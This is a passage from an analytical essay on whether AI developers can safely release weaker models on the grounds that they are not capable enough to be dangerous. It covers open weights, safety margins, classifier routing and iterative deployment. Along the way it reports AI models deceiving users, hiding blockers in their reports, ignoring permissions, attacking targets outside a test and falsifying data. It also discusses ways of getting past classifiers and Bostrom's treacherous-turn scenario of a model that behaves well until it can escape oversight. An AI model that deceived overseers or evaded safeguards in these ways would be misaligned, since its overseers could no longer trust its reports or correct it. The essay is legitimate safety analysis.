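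AI self-improvement followed a similar course. Wallace and colleagues left it out of their 2025 study partly because OpenAI's models were not close to the High threshold. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first released OpenAI model to reach that threshold, as thezvi notes. These ratings show how long OpenAI could cite its models' lack of capability as a reason for release before it needed another. They don't establish when a model became dangerous, because they are OpenAI's judgments about its own policy thresholds.

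### Why open weights make the window permanent

When a hosted model no longer falls below the line, the company can withdraw it, or keep it on sale and rely on safeguards instead. OpenAI did the latter in cybersecurity. In its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up both options. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they train it further. Once the weights are public, the third premise has to hold for as long as copies survive, against the best harness, the best training data and the weakest defences that exist at any point in that period.

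OpenAI tried to test this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing time, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which took little effort and didn't damage its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

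The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and in OpenAI's tests the biology version beat o3 by one point on one evaluation and did worse on the rest. In SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3. The hacking version hardly improved. It could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and other methods of bringing out its abilities added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group concluded from this work that the model did not reach High in either area.

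This is much better evidence for an inability argument than a test of the released version, which scored zero on one of the biology tests because it refuses dangerous questions. It measures part of g directly by giving the attacker's tools to people who know how to use them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data, used a simple harness and did not restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

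The study also measured what an attacker could do in 2025, but someone who downloaded the weights that year can still train them in 2028 with the data and methods available then. The margin in biology was already small, since OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product released the previous month, as High.

Developers can try to keep a model below the line by removing dangerous material from its training data, but the results have been mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective for open models of proteins, though the effect might not last once someone trained the model further.

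A good reply to the worry about 2028 is that attackers will probably have much stronger open models by then, and few will bother with gpt-oss. An old open model may therefore become irrelevant before it becomes dangerous. But this is little comfort if developers use the same kind of argument to justify releasing the stronger models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could move step by step to High or Critical, each adding only a little to what was already available.

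### How far open models are behind

AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models from 2026, were about as good at cyberattacks as hosted models released four to seven months before them. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But the NCSC expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027.

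If the lag of four to seven months holds for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model that matches it would appear between January and April 2027. Refusals and monitoring on the hosted version would then give defenders only four to seven months to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* also reports that open models are much cheaper to run.

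Greenblatt thinks publishing a model's weights can be justified even after the model crosses a danger threshold. He estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like COVID. He thinks the benefits probably outweigh these deaths, because researchers outside the companies could study the models freely and the public would learn what AI can do, which might reduce the larger risk that AI takes over. Still, he would not campaign for the release, which he says would cause many deaths for an uncertain benefit.

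The argument depends heavily on how much researchers would use the weights. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which take longer to become dangerous. If that is right, publishing only small models would keep most of the benefit with much less risk. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was very uncertain, but expected researchers to use bigger models over time.

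He would probably oppose open release once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or could copy themselves and survive on their own. The doubling that METR's redacted study claimed for Anthropic would already exceed the first limit, if the two figures measure the same thing. The models behind that doubling are not open, but with a lag of several months, open models might reach the same level during 2027. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, his limits are therefore much closer than they looked in 2025.

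### Safety margins

A developer can allow for all this by keeping a safety margin, a distance between the measured capability and the threshold. The formula gives the size it needs. To stay safe for *m* months, T has to be at least g × 2^(m/d) times C. With a threshold of 40 hours, a doubling time of four months and g = 3, the margins are:

| Period to cover | T must exceed C by a factor of | Highest safe measured horizon |
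|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 7 hours 56 minutes |
| 6 months | 8.5 | 4 hours 43 minutes |
| 12 months | 24 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 24 months | 192 | 12.5 minutes |

GPT-5, at 214 minutes, had enough margin for six months but not for a year. METR's choice to forecast six months ahead therefore looks reasonable, provided somebody repeats the assessment before the six months are up.

Other developers and researchers have used different periods. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched allows for a year of better prompting and software. That may be enough for one frozen model, but a year of progress from new models would multiply capability by eight, even without counting anything the testers missed. The staff survey that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6 covered only the next three months. A period that short is easier to forecast, but the company has to repeat the survey every quarter.

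Many margins are measured in something other than time. OpenAI's 80% mark on a biology test is a score, and converting the distance from 63% to 80% into time requires knowing how fast scores rise. Recent experience suggests that they can rise very fast. On another of Irregular's tests, the average success rate went from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That increase, in one release, is larger than a 30-point margin, which would have seemed generous in July.

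AISI sensibly advises trusting an inability argument less as results approach a threshold, but at this speed a developer may get only one warning. A model can be comfortably below the line in one round of tests and its successor above it in the next. Testing during training as well as before release would give the developer more chances to notice that a model is nearing the line.

Public rules don't remove this difficulty for open-weight models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release. As Özcan and colleagues describe it, the Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Safety then depends entirely on how far below the line the model is when it is published. For gpt-oss, the margin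 was wide in cybersecurity, where the model failed every simulated attack it tried without hints. In biology, it was roughly the gap between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had closed in about three months.

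## Releasing a weaker model while a stronger one is held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model for safety reasons and released weaker ones in the meantime. A company that does this may be relying on the weaker model's inability to do severe harm, on its safeguards or on its good behaviour. The companies often give several of these reasons at once, so it takes some work to tell which one the release depends on.

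### Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but did not put it on general sale. It still published a 244-page model card, which, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was its first for a model that customers couldn't buy. Selected companies got access through a consortium called Project Glasswing to harden existing code against such abilities. TechYes' *Anthropic claude opus 4 7 cybersecurity* names Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, Google, Apple and Microsoft among the partners. Each flaw they fix makes attacks a little harder, so holding Mythos Preview back may also have raised how capable Anthropic's later models would have to be to be dangerous.

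The new abilities had appeared quickly. WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog, quotes Anthropic's security researchers, who had written a month earlier that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In Anthropic's tests, the model's success rate at exploiting flaws was near 0%.

About a week after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded the model was weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had promised to test new safeguards against cyberattacks on less capable models first, and Opus 4.7 was the first of these. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the safeguards automatically detect and block prohibited or high-risk requests. During training, Anthropic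 had also experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities specifically.

This argument is mostly a comparison. Anthropic said that an Opus model would not pose the same level of risk as Mythos Preview, which is true of many models, including some dangerous ones. The near-zero success rate of Opus 4.6 comes closer to showing inability, because it measures what a model can do and not just how it ranks. But that result is for the previous model, and Opus 4.7 did better on a range of benchmarks. Anthropic said it experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities, but that statement does not establish how well the experiment worked.

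The system card for Opus 4.7, as quoted by TechYes, also states that the model did not advance Anthropic's "capability frontier", because Mythos Preview had scored higher on every relevant evaluation. Mythos Preview is an odd baseline, since the public's risk depends on the models people can use, and hardly anyone had access to it. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 would probably have been its most capable model and would have advanced the frontier, even though its weights and dangers would have been the same.

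The better reason for releasing Opus 4.7 was that it let Anthropic test its safeguards where a failure would do less harm. Attackers find weaknesses that a company's own testers miss, and it is better for them to find these in a less capable model. The model doesn't have to be harmless for this reasoning to hold, as long as its failures are tolerable. But attackers have less reason to spend weeks trying to break the safeguards of a model that won't help them much, so if the safeguards hold for a few months on a weak model, that is only modest evidence that they would hold on a strong one.

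Anthropic relied on both the model's weakness and safeguards when it released Opus 4.7. It published some evidence of the weakness, and adding safeguards was sensible if it wasn't sure that the weakness was enough to make the release safe.

### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Less than eight weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted some safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of danger. *Behold Mythos!* lists these classifiers only for Fable 5.

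When the classifiers flag a request about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, the previous flagship, instead of Fable 5. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Anthropic thus uses an inability argument within the product. The classifiers make the strong model safe by keeping dangerous requests away from it, and the weak model can safely receive them because it can't fulfil them.

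To illustrate with invented numbers how much the product depends on each part, suppose Fable 5 would succeed at half of the dangerous requests that reach it.

| Dangerous requests the classifiers catch | Opus 4.8's success at those requests | Dangerous requests that succeed overall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 10% | 10.4% |
| 90% | 1% | 5.9% |

In the top row, the 1% of requests that slip through contribute half a percentage point, and Opus 4.8 contributes the remaining one point. As the classifiers improve, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the weaker model. Refusing flagged requests outright would remove that part of the risk. Anthropic presumably prefers to hand them to the weaker model because classifiers also flag honest questions, and a chemistry student would much rather get an answer from an older model than none. This may even help safety, since a company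 can use stricter classifiers if false alarms do little harm to customers.

The arithmetic assumes that each person asks once. An attacker who tries 20 phrasings of a request has an 18% chance of getting at least one past classifiers that miss 1%, if the attempts are independent. Closing accounts after repeated attempts would lower that figure. The arithmetic also treats the two models separately, but a user might give Fable 5 the harmless-looking parts of a task and Opus 4.8 only the rest. A developer would have to test the two models together to know whether Opus 4.8's weakness still protects anyone.

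Anthropic has kept the two-name arrangement. On the page for its later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic acknowledges that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks. Most of the benchmark scores there for Fable 5.2 were measured with its safeguards on. Customers can use those scores to see what they are buying, but the scores could not support an inability argument about the underlying model, which has to hold with the safeguards off.

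### The claim of no added risk

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's restrictions led to the US export directive. Anthropic argued in its defence that less capable models could find the same flaws.

The claim in this defence is that Fable 5 could find the flaws, but that the world is no worse off for it because people could already find them by other means. The defence is easy to mistake for an inability argument because it also mentions weaker models, but an inability argument depends on Fable 5 being unable to find the flaws. If a model at 5 on the earlier scale can do something, the threshold for doing it is at most 5, and Fable 5, at 8 for example, is well past it.

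Whether a claim of no added risk is true depends on what else is available. Suppose two companies each sell a model that can find a dangerous kind of flaw. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. But if both withdrew, attackers would have neither. The claim that a model can't find the flaw doesn't have this problem, because its truth doesn't depend on what competitors do.

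To show that Fable 5 added no risk, Anthropic would also have to look beyond the flaws that somebody happened to find, and compare everything an attacker could do with a bypassed Fable 5 to everything the attacker could do without it. Amazon's researchers showed that a disguised request could reach the strong model. If the disguise works for flaws that weaker models can find, it may work for some that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview two months earlier because of such flaws. A stronger model may also find the same flaws faster, or in more systems for the same money.

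The defence and the handover are also in some tension. The handover is safe because Opus 4.8 can't complete dangerous requests, but the defence is that less capable models can find these flaws. If Opus 4.8 is one of those models, handing it a request to find them doesn't prevent much. The two claims are consistent if finding the flaws is not itself a severe harm, which is quite plausible because Opus 4.6 could find and fix flaws well but almost never exploit them. In that case, Anthropic should have argued that the bypass gave no access to the dangerous step, which is exploiting the flaws. That defence would have been stronger, and testers could check it directly by using the same bypass to try to get working exploits out of Fable 5.

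The US government evidently didn't find the defence reassuring enough at first. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi says he thinks the White House misunderstood what was and wasn't worrying about Fable 5, and that he expected it to make the same mistake about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When he wrote, only customers the White House had specifically approved could use Sol. He may be right about the particular bypass. But if officials learn that a handover can fail, and can't compare a bypassed Fable 5 with everything else on the market themselves, they have some reason to ask for a pause until somebody does.

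A claim that a model adds no risk can be a good reason to release it. Nobody would withhold a chemistry textbook for containing facts that every library already had. A developer making this claim should say which alternatives it is comparing the model with, whether attackers can use them without safeguards, and how long the comparison will hold. It should also be willing to reconsider if the alternatives disappear.

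### GPT-6.1 Astra and a problem of behaviour

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Bloomberg (2026) quotes OpenAI as dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users about its work.

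These are complaints about propensity. OpenAI did not say that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed a new capability threshold, and GPT-6 Astra, on sale since early September, was already at the highest level for cybersecurity. So capability, at least as measured by the thresholds, did not separate the shelved model from the one on sale. OpenAI even extended the use of GPT-6 Astra, and a day after the announcement it added an appendix to that model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on it.

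OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it said came close to Astra. A company that holds back a model for overstepping can justify releasing a sibling by showing either that the sibling oversteps less or that it is too weak for its oversteps to do severe harm. The first argument relies on good behaviour, so the sibling's weakness is irrelevant. The second is difficult to make for a model whose selling point is that it is nearly as good as the flagship.

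"Close" also tells a reader very little about which side of a threshold a model is on. Suppose a developer knows that its stronger model, at 8, can cause a certain harm. It has no idea where the danger threshold lies, except that it is somewhere between 2 and 8 and equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The chance that a weaker model falls below the threshold then depends on how much weaker it is:

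| Capability of the weaker model | Chance that it is too weak to cause the harm |
|---|---|
| 7.8 | 3% |
| 7 | 17% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 83% |

A developer with good tests could establish that even a model at 7.8 was below the threshold. Without such tests, the weaker model's lower capability is little evidence of safety unless it is far behind the stronger one. A company that tells customers the gap is small can't base its safety argument on a large gap without further evidence.

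The next pair of models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, better shows how small these differences can be. OpenAI reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. On the browser-exploitation test described earlier, Sol was only three points behind GPT-6.2 Astra and far ahead of GPT-6 Astra, the previous generation's flagship, which OpenAI had launched as a Critical model eleven weeks before.

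According to thezvi, Sol and Astra are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but differ substantially on several other tests. A developer should therefore compare the models on the specific ability it is worried about, because an average may hide a large difference in virology or no difference in hacking.

### GPT-6.2 and a different argument for each danger

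On 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. Although OpenAI had a still stronger model internally, it had not solved the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra by making GPT-6.2 Astra weak.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings from the system card. OpenAI's argument has to be different for each danger:

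| Danger | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | What the release depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Critical | Safeguards and good behaviour, for both models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | High | Safeguards against the harms at High, inability for those at Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High | For Astra, safeguards at High and inability at Critical; for Sol, inability |

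OpenAI still makes inability arguments in the release. It claims that neither model can do what the Critical level for biology describes, and that Sol can't contribute to AI research at the High level. A reader who hears only that Astra is "Critical", or that its safeguards are OpenAI's strongest yet, would miss this.

A small gap between siblings did matter for the self-improvement rating, because OpenAI's threshold fell inside it. OpenAI's tests for that rating include finding out why research experiments failed, writing faster low-level programs for OpenAI's chips, cutting the time needed to train a small language model, improving an already trained model within a fixed budget, and competing in machine-learning contests. thezvi calls Astra's improvement on the small-model test a huge jump. He thinks these tests don't give a great picture by themselves, but are good enough when combined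 with what staff learn from using the models. If he is right, the claim that Sol is below High rests partly on OpenAI staff's impressions, which outsiders can't check.

OpenAI found that both models had become easier to jailbreak, which means getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. It adjusted what the models refuse in high-risk areas, and thezvi calls the problem partly mitigated. Jailbreaks are a serious problem for cyberattacks, where OpenAI relies on safeguards, because they give users access to abilities the models really have. They matter much less for the highest level of biological danger if OpenAI is right that the models lack the abilities needed for it, since a jailbreak can't bring out an ability that a model doesn't have.

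OpenAI's safeguards also rely on the models behaving well. OpenAI says that during training it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its developers intend, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring. Alignment and other controls become more important as a model gains wider access. Customers want an agent that can use the internet and their own files, so OpenAI relies most on a model's good behaviour when the model is hardest to isolate. To address this, OpenAI says it holds safety reviews and collects evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This is reasonable if the tests can be trusted, which is harder to know when the model recognises that it is being tested.

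A model's skill in one area can also undermine an inability argument about another. If a model is very good at training other models, a user might use it to improve an open-weight biology model and get biological help that the first model couldn't give. OpenAI's test of improving an already trained model measures something close to that skill. When a model reaches High for self-improvement, its developer should therefore recheck any inability argument about biology that assumed the attacker would use the model by itself. The same applies to skill at cyberattacks, because a sufficiently capable agent might steal a more dangerous model's weights.

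thezvi reaches a related conclusion by another route. He doubts that GPT-6.2 belongs at Critical for biology, but isn't confident, and says he would worry more if the models were not already Critical for cybersecurity. One way to understand this is that OpenAI's strictest monitoring and containment are already in place because of the cyber rating, so a mistake about biology would do less damage than it otherwise might. Only the general protections carry over in this way. A classifier that recognises requests for malware won't recognise a question about viruses.

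Commercial pressure may have affected the timing. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. But OpenAI had given up an October launch despite much the same pressure, which makes it more believable that the company would also have held GPT-6.2 back if the model had failed its tests.

### Faults that siblings share

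A weaker model may have the same faults as a stronger one from the same family, because companies usually train both by similar methods, often on much of the same data and with the same ways of judging their answers. If those methods reward a model for claiming success when it has failed, the weaker model can learn to do this as easily as the stronger one.

thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For instance, an agent might tell a user that it has finished migrating customer records without mentioning that it skipped the ones it couldn't read. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" and gives it its own page in the system card. Poor reporting was also one of the reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The card compares GPT-6.2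 only with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model, but OpenAI had clearly not got rid of this kind of fault in seven weeks, and choosing Sol over Astra wouldn't have avoided it.

A defender of releasing the weaker model can reply that the same fault does less harm in a less capable model. An agent that ignores its permissions will do less damage if it can't also break through security controls. OpenAI could make a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol in July, because in its tests the model found security flaws and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out a whole attack on hardened targets by itself. thezvi read the same system card and found that Sol was too ready to ignore users' restrictions and had a problem with lying. Those faults were worrying for anyone who gave it access to important files. If OpenAI's tests were right, they still couldn't lead to an autonomous attack on a well-defended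 power company, though a poorly defended one might have been less safe. Even this was limited reassurance, since unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face that same month.

The reply works for severe harms that the weaker model can't cause. It is less convincing for ordinary damage, because people use cheaper models more, and smaller harms can add up to a larger total. Suppose Sol costs a fifth as much per task as Astra, so a company can buy either 1,000 tasks from Astra or 5,000 from Sol. Suppose also that both models overstep in 1% of tasks, and that an overstep costs $10,000 on average with Astra and $4,000 with Sol. Astra then causes 10 oversteps and $100,000 of damage, while Sol causes 50 oversteps and $200,000. OpenAI says that many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model, so heavier use is a real possibility.

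The weaker model may also have worse faults than the stronger one. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was a later model trained with newer methods, so this doesn't show that capability improves behaviour. But a company that had kept Sol on sale and withheld Astra because it was stronger would have left its customers with the model that was flagged more often. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, which makes its lower number of flags a little less reassuring.

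The argument that a weaker model does less harm has to be checked separately for each danger GPT-6.2 Sol poses. OpenAI rates Sol below High for self-improvement, so a tendency to misreport its work should do less damage to AI research than the same tendency in Astra. But OpenAI rates both models Critical for cyberattacks, so Sol's slightly lower score on a browser test will not protect anyone if it ignores its permissions in that area.

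## What the safe release of weak models shows about stronger ones

AI companies also claim that releasing models while they are weak makes later, stronger models safer. This goes further than the inability argument, which is only that a release will do no severe harm.

### Learning from models in use

OpenAI calls its version of this idea iterative deployment. It releases a series of gradually stronger systems and uses its experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that the company has to learn by deploying less powerful versions, so that it rarely faces a problem it has only one chance to get right. OpenAI also expected a gradual transition to give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulations.

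OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, bases this on the assumption that AI progress is continuous, so each system is much like the last and the faults of one are a guide to the next. If AI instead went from toy problems to changing the world in one jump, experience with early systems would teach developers very little. They could at best practise by treating weak systems with far more caution than they needed. OpenAI now explains its decision to withhold GPT-2 this way, and has since come to expect continuous progress.

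Some evidence suggests that using a model reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring entire runs, and then restored limited access. OpenAI would much rather find such faults now than in a model that can do more damage.

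OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but the users were its own staff. The example therefore supports introducing a model gradually more strongly than it supports selling it. Unlike staff, some members of the public want to misuse the model and will put real effort into it. A company therefore learns more from a public release about misuse than about misaligned action, much of which it can observe in-house.

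Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes part of the company's account of its history. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) also reports his concern that the 2025 post subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer. A good experience with the previous model doesn't meet that burden, and OpenAI concedes in the same post that insights from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones.

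### Time for everyone else to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that the first model with a given ability is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a high-end home computer may be enough. She argues that governments therefore can't keep a given ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, out of reach for long without more and more invasive controls.

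However, they get some time between the first frontier model with the ability and the first widely available one. Toner calls this an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by improving security at power companies, screening DNA orders or stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more such work to complement restrictions on the models.

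Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying wide access. Suppose experts foresee an ability six months before a frontier model has it, and open models catch up seven months later, the upper end of AISI's recent estimate for cyberattacks. Society then has 13 months to prepare, which is long enough to fix many software flaws but probably not to replace the old equipment in a national power grid. Toner accepts that some buffers may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

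The buffer exists because a stronger model is not yet widely available, not because weak models were released. A company uses the buffer by holding the stronger model back and telling defenders what it can do, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. Weak releases help indirectly, since people who use a model at work are more likely to take the next one seriously than people who have only read about it. But the buffer ends if a company publishes the weights of a model that already has the ability.

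Toner limits her argument to misuse. Societies have a lot of practice adapting to bad people using new tools, but she is much less confident that they could adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) how a good record could mislead people about such machines. He imagines decades in which driverless vehicles, drones and other systems get steadily smarter. The early ones cause accidents and the later ones cause fewer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Developers then build a system far more capable than the rest, find it friendly and cooperative in a closed test environment, and let it out. The danger arises in five steps:

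1. The system has goals that its developers would not approve of.
2. It is capable enough to work out that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew.
3. While it is weak, they can do this, so it serves its own goals best by behaving well.
4. A well-intentioned system would behave well too, so the developers see the same record either way.
5. When the system is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it has no more reason to pretend, and acts on its real goals.

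Bostrom calls the last step the treacherous turn. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses a similar comparison, in which a stock trader who is very good at covering his tracks looks as law-abiding as an honest one.

The turn can be sudden even if capability grows smoothly, which is a problem for OpenAI's reasoning from continuous progress. Suppose that, by the system's own standards, being caught would be nine times as bad as success would be good. It should then act only if its chance of success is above 90%. Its behaviour stays the same as that chance rises from 1% to 89%, then changes once the chance passes 90%.

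Bostrom adds a version without deception. A system whose goal is to make its owner happy will at first be helpful, because it has no better method. Once it is capable of brain surgery, it may find that implanting electrodes in the owner's brain works better. Its earlier helpfulness was sincere but did not show what it would do later.

A company that releases a model because it is too weak to be dangerous is predicting that the model will cause no severe harm, whatever its goals are. If two years pass without a catastrophe, the company has some evidence that the model was weak, but almost none that its goals were good.

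The best reply is that present models, unlike Bostrom's patient schemer, misbehave when they have little to gain. People catch them, and developers can learn from the faults. OpenAI and Apollo Research found covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, in 13% of their tests of o3. AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises, and OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This looks more like a model interpreting vague rules loosely than one waiting for a better opportunity, although AISI warns that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated.

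They can also train the faults away, but the evidence then becomes harder to interpret. Training reduced o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI acknowledges that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the result. In a later test by Apollo, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days.

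Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has bad goals, then tests the model and finds nothing wrong. If a model with bad goals would reveal them 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would reveal them half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. If it would never reveal them, the chance stays at 10%, however long the clean record. A clean record can therefore reassure a developer about a model that is bad at hiding its goals, but it becomes less reassuring as models get better at telling when someone is watching.

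### Too weak to stop anyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a different objection in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that even if a careful developer builds only weak systems, somebody else will eventually be able to build a dangerous one and will do so. To be safe, the careful developer would have to use its own system to prevent this. His example is melting all the world's advanced AI chips, though he does not recommend it. He argues that a system able to do anything so drastic could also do enormous harm, so it would not be weak enough to be safe. If a weak system were enough, he adds, people could probably do the job already without AI.

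On the scale used earlier, with the danger threshold at 6, he claims that stopping everyone else takes a system above 6, perhaps at 8. If he is right, no model can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to protect the world. Selling a model at 5 would then leave the larger danger unchanged, though that doesn't make selling it wrong.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no single act has to remove the danger. Weaker systems can help with alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and do useful work that leaves fewer easy opportunities for a dangerous system to exploit. Each of these reduces the risk somewhat. Governments might also use ordinary law to prevent dangerous projects, if weaker models give them enough evidence and time.

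Another reply is that weak models can raise the danger threshold by helping defenders fix flaws. This argument is most convincing against attackers whose models are no better than the defenders', and much less so against a system far more capable than anything the defenders have.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, seems to accept part of Yudkowsky's claim. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI, which will take powerful, aligned systems. If so, experience with weak models is useful only insofar as it helps developers align or control strong ones. Christiano's reply gives weak models a larger role, because even partial help is useful. I find his reply more persuasive for misuse, where patching software and screening orders clearly do some good. Nobody has much evidence either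 way about a system that outclasses everyone's defences.

### Revenue from the weak model

A safe release can also make the next model more dangerous by causing it to be developed sooner. Customers pay for the weak model, the company spends the money on computing power, and its competitors hurry to respond. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment and said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between upsides and downsides shifted. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was trying to win back business customers from Anthropic, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

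A harmless release can still leave a developer less prepared for stronger models if it takes away more time than its lessons save. Suppose a developer needs 24 months of safety work before it can control its next big model, and the model is 18 months away. It will be six months short. If it releases a weak model and what it learns saves four months of work, it needs only 20 months. But if the revenue and competition from the release bring the big model forward by six months, it has only 12 months and is eight months short.

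A company can fairly answer that revenue also pays for safety research, and that if it stayed out of the market, its competitors would take the customers and revenue. The second point may be a good reason for one company to go ahead, but it does not show that the industry as a whole is safer as a result.

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is sceptical about promises to be careful later. It compares OpenAI's 2023 post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison looks a little harsh after 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although it had a replacement on sale within two months. OpenAI also says in *Built for broad benefit* that the world should be able to slow frontier development when safety needs time to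 catch up.

### Reading a model's reasoning

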